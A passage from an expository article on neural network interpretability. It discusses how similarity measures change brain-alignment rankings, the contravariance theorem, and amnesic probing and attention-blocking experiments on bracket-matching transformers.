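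A probe score avoids this problem because it is computed for a specified target. A high R² on held-out data guarantees that the probe can decode that target from similar inputs. But pooled R², when the target has many coordinates, and reverse R² are still weighted by variance, and there is still no universal threshold for a good score.

Artificial data of this kind can prove that a high score is possible even when information is missing, but it can't show how often this happens. Optimisation can raise the score by any available means, and a network trained on a task might never produce similar data. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend partly on the optimisation method.

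### Which network looks most like a brain

Disagreements between measures also affect published rankings. In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (2024, revised in July 2026), Soni, Srivastava and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain changes with the measure. A claim that one network is more brain-like than another may therefore hold only for the measure used.

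*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 80 vision models on 69 tests of similarity to humans or other primates, most of them from the Brain-Score benchmark. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.198, so which model ranks first overall depends on how one combines the tests. The low correlation doesn't mean that any of the tests is faulty, because they cover different brain areas and behaviours as well as using different formulas.

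Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores. Behavioural scores vary more between models, so they dominate the average, much as a high-variance coordinate dominates pooled R². The two models with the best overall scores came 71st and 75th on the neural scores. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the original.

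By contrast, Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call the search for the right metric "a bit moot". They argue that a hard task has few efficient solutions, so networks that solve it must resemble each other by any reasonable measure. Their main theorem applies when the activations of two networks are related by a linear transformation at each of two neighbouring layers. If the task requires at least $m$ of the $d$ units in the earlier layer, at least a fraction $m/d$ of those units must match one to one. For example, if a task needs 600 of 768 units, at least 78% of the units must match.

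The theorem assumes a perfect linear match, but the disagreements are mostly about partial ones. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches, but they have not calculated the constants in these versions for real networks. Researchers often attach probes to a transformer's residual stream, the running total that carries activations from layer to layer, but Yamins and Nayebi found that the result doesn't hold there.

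*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) supports part of their argument. It studies simple linear networks, in which many different sets of weights compute the same function. When nothing else constrained the weights, the similarity between two networks varied unpredictably, even if they computed the same function. The similarity became stable when further constraints allowed only one arrangement of the activations. A similarity score is therefore most informative about function when the task and the training allow few such arrangements.

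Similar activations can also hide differences in how networks work. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of networks to recognise handwritten digits. They planted a difference by giving one group an extra training goal that changed how its units were organised. CKA, a fit based on Procrustes and a third common measure showed no significant change, even though the groups differed in their connections and in how well they coped with unfamiliar images.

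### Removing what a probe finds

To test whether a network uses what a probe decodes, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a widely used intervention in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They remove a property from the activations and check whether the network's predictions change. The basic step is

$$h' = h - Ph,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $P$ picks out the part of it that lies along the probe's directions. One such step may not be enough, because the activations can hold the same property in other directions too. The method therefore trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the removal until linear probes fail.

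Sharma and colleagues applied this kind of removal to the transformers that they had trained on nested brackets, where the choice of metric had affected how decodable depth and distance looked. For distance, they removed between 2 and 32 of the 64 dimensions and compared the result with removing the same number of random ones:

| Dimensions removed | Loss of accuracy, distance probe's directions | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
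|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 30 points |
| 8 | 2 points | 49 points |
| 16 | 32 points | 63 points |
| 32 | 46 points | 75 points |

Removing a few of the distance probe's directions had almost no effect. Removing the depth probe's directions did not hurt performance in networks trained on harder versions of the task, where the probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. A high R² therefore did not show that the network's answers depended on those directions.

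These results are weaker evidence that the network ignores distance. The distance probe had a negative R² even on ordinary sequences, so it may not have found the directions that encode distance. A drop in accuracy also needs a control, because removing eight random directions, which target no variable, nearly halved the network's accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues tested a third variable, the most recent bracket still open, by blocking attention to it. When a network trained on the harder versions closes a bracket, over 98% of the attention weight in its second layer goes to that open bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on long-distance brackets by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. They conclude that the network relies on this connection rather than on the depth and distance that probes can decode.

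The connection clearly matters, but comparing it with depth and distance changes both the variable and the type of intervention. A probe could also read the type of the open bracket from the activations with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed that probe's direction, as they had done for depth and distance, this again had a much smaller effect than blocking the connection. So a variable that the network certainly needs also looked relatively unimportant under this test.

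Timing may explain part of this. To find where the network retrieves the open bracket, the researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong type and then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. Copying them at the closing bracket before the second layer's attention step did not restore the right answer, but copying them after it always did. Only the failure is informative, because copying after that step makes the rest of the calculation identical to the original and so guarantees success. The probes read the activations at the end of that layer, when the network has already retrieved the bracket, so removing depth or distance there can't show whether the retrieval needed them.

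From another experiment, they conclude that the attention step probably does use the decodable information. Attention sets its weights by comparing queries and keys, two sets of numbers calculated from the activations. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. But they compared this drop with the weak effect of removing the directions from the activations, not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, so some of it may be unrelated to depth or distance.

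The answer can also differ between networks trained the same way. One network learned to find the open bracket in its first layer instead of its second and did about as well. In a similar experiment with English sentences, blocking the second layer's connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth passed some of the information through its first layer, so reducing its accuracy to chance required blocking both connections.

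Interventions can also change more than the intended variable. Suppose a network stores two variables along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing the first variable's direction also removes 36% of the second's variance ($0.6^2$), so a change in behaviour could come from either. Removal can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and this alone may change the network's behaviour.

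Replacing a variable's value is usually more informative than removing it, because researchers can then use an interpretation to predict the network's new answer. Damaging something else in the network could easily make its answer wrong, but would rarely produce the predicted one. Ehrlich and colleagues intervened on belief states in this way. For most language models, researchers can't calculate the right answer as exactly as Ehrlich and colleagues could, but they can still state the expected change before intervening.
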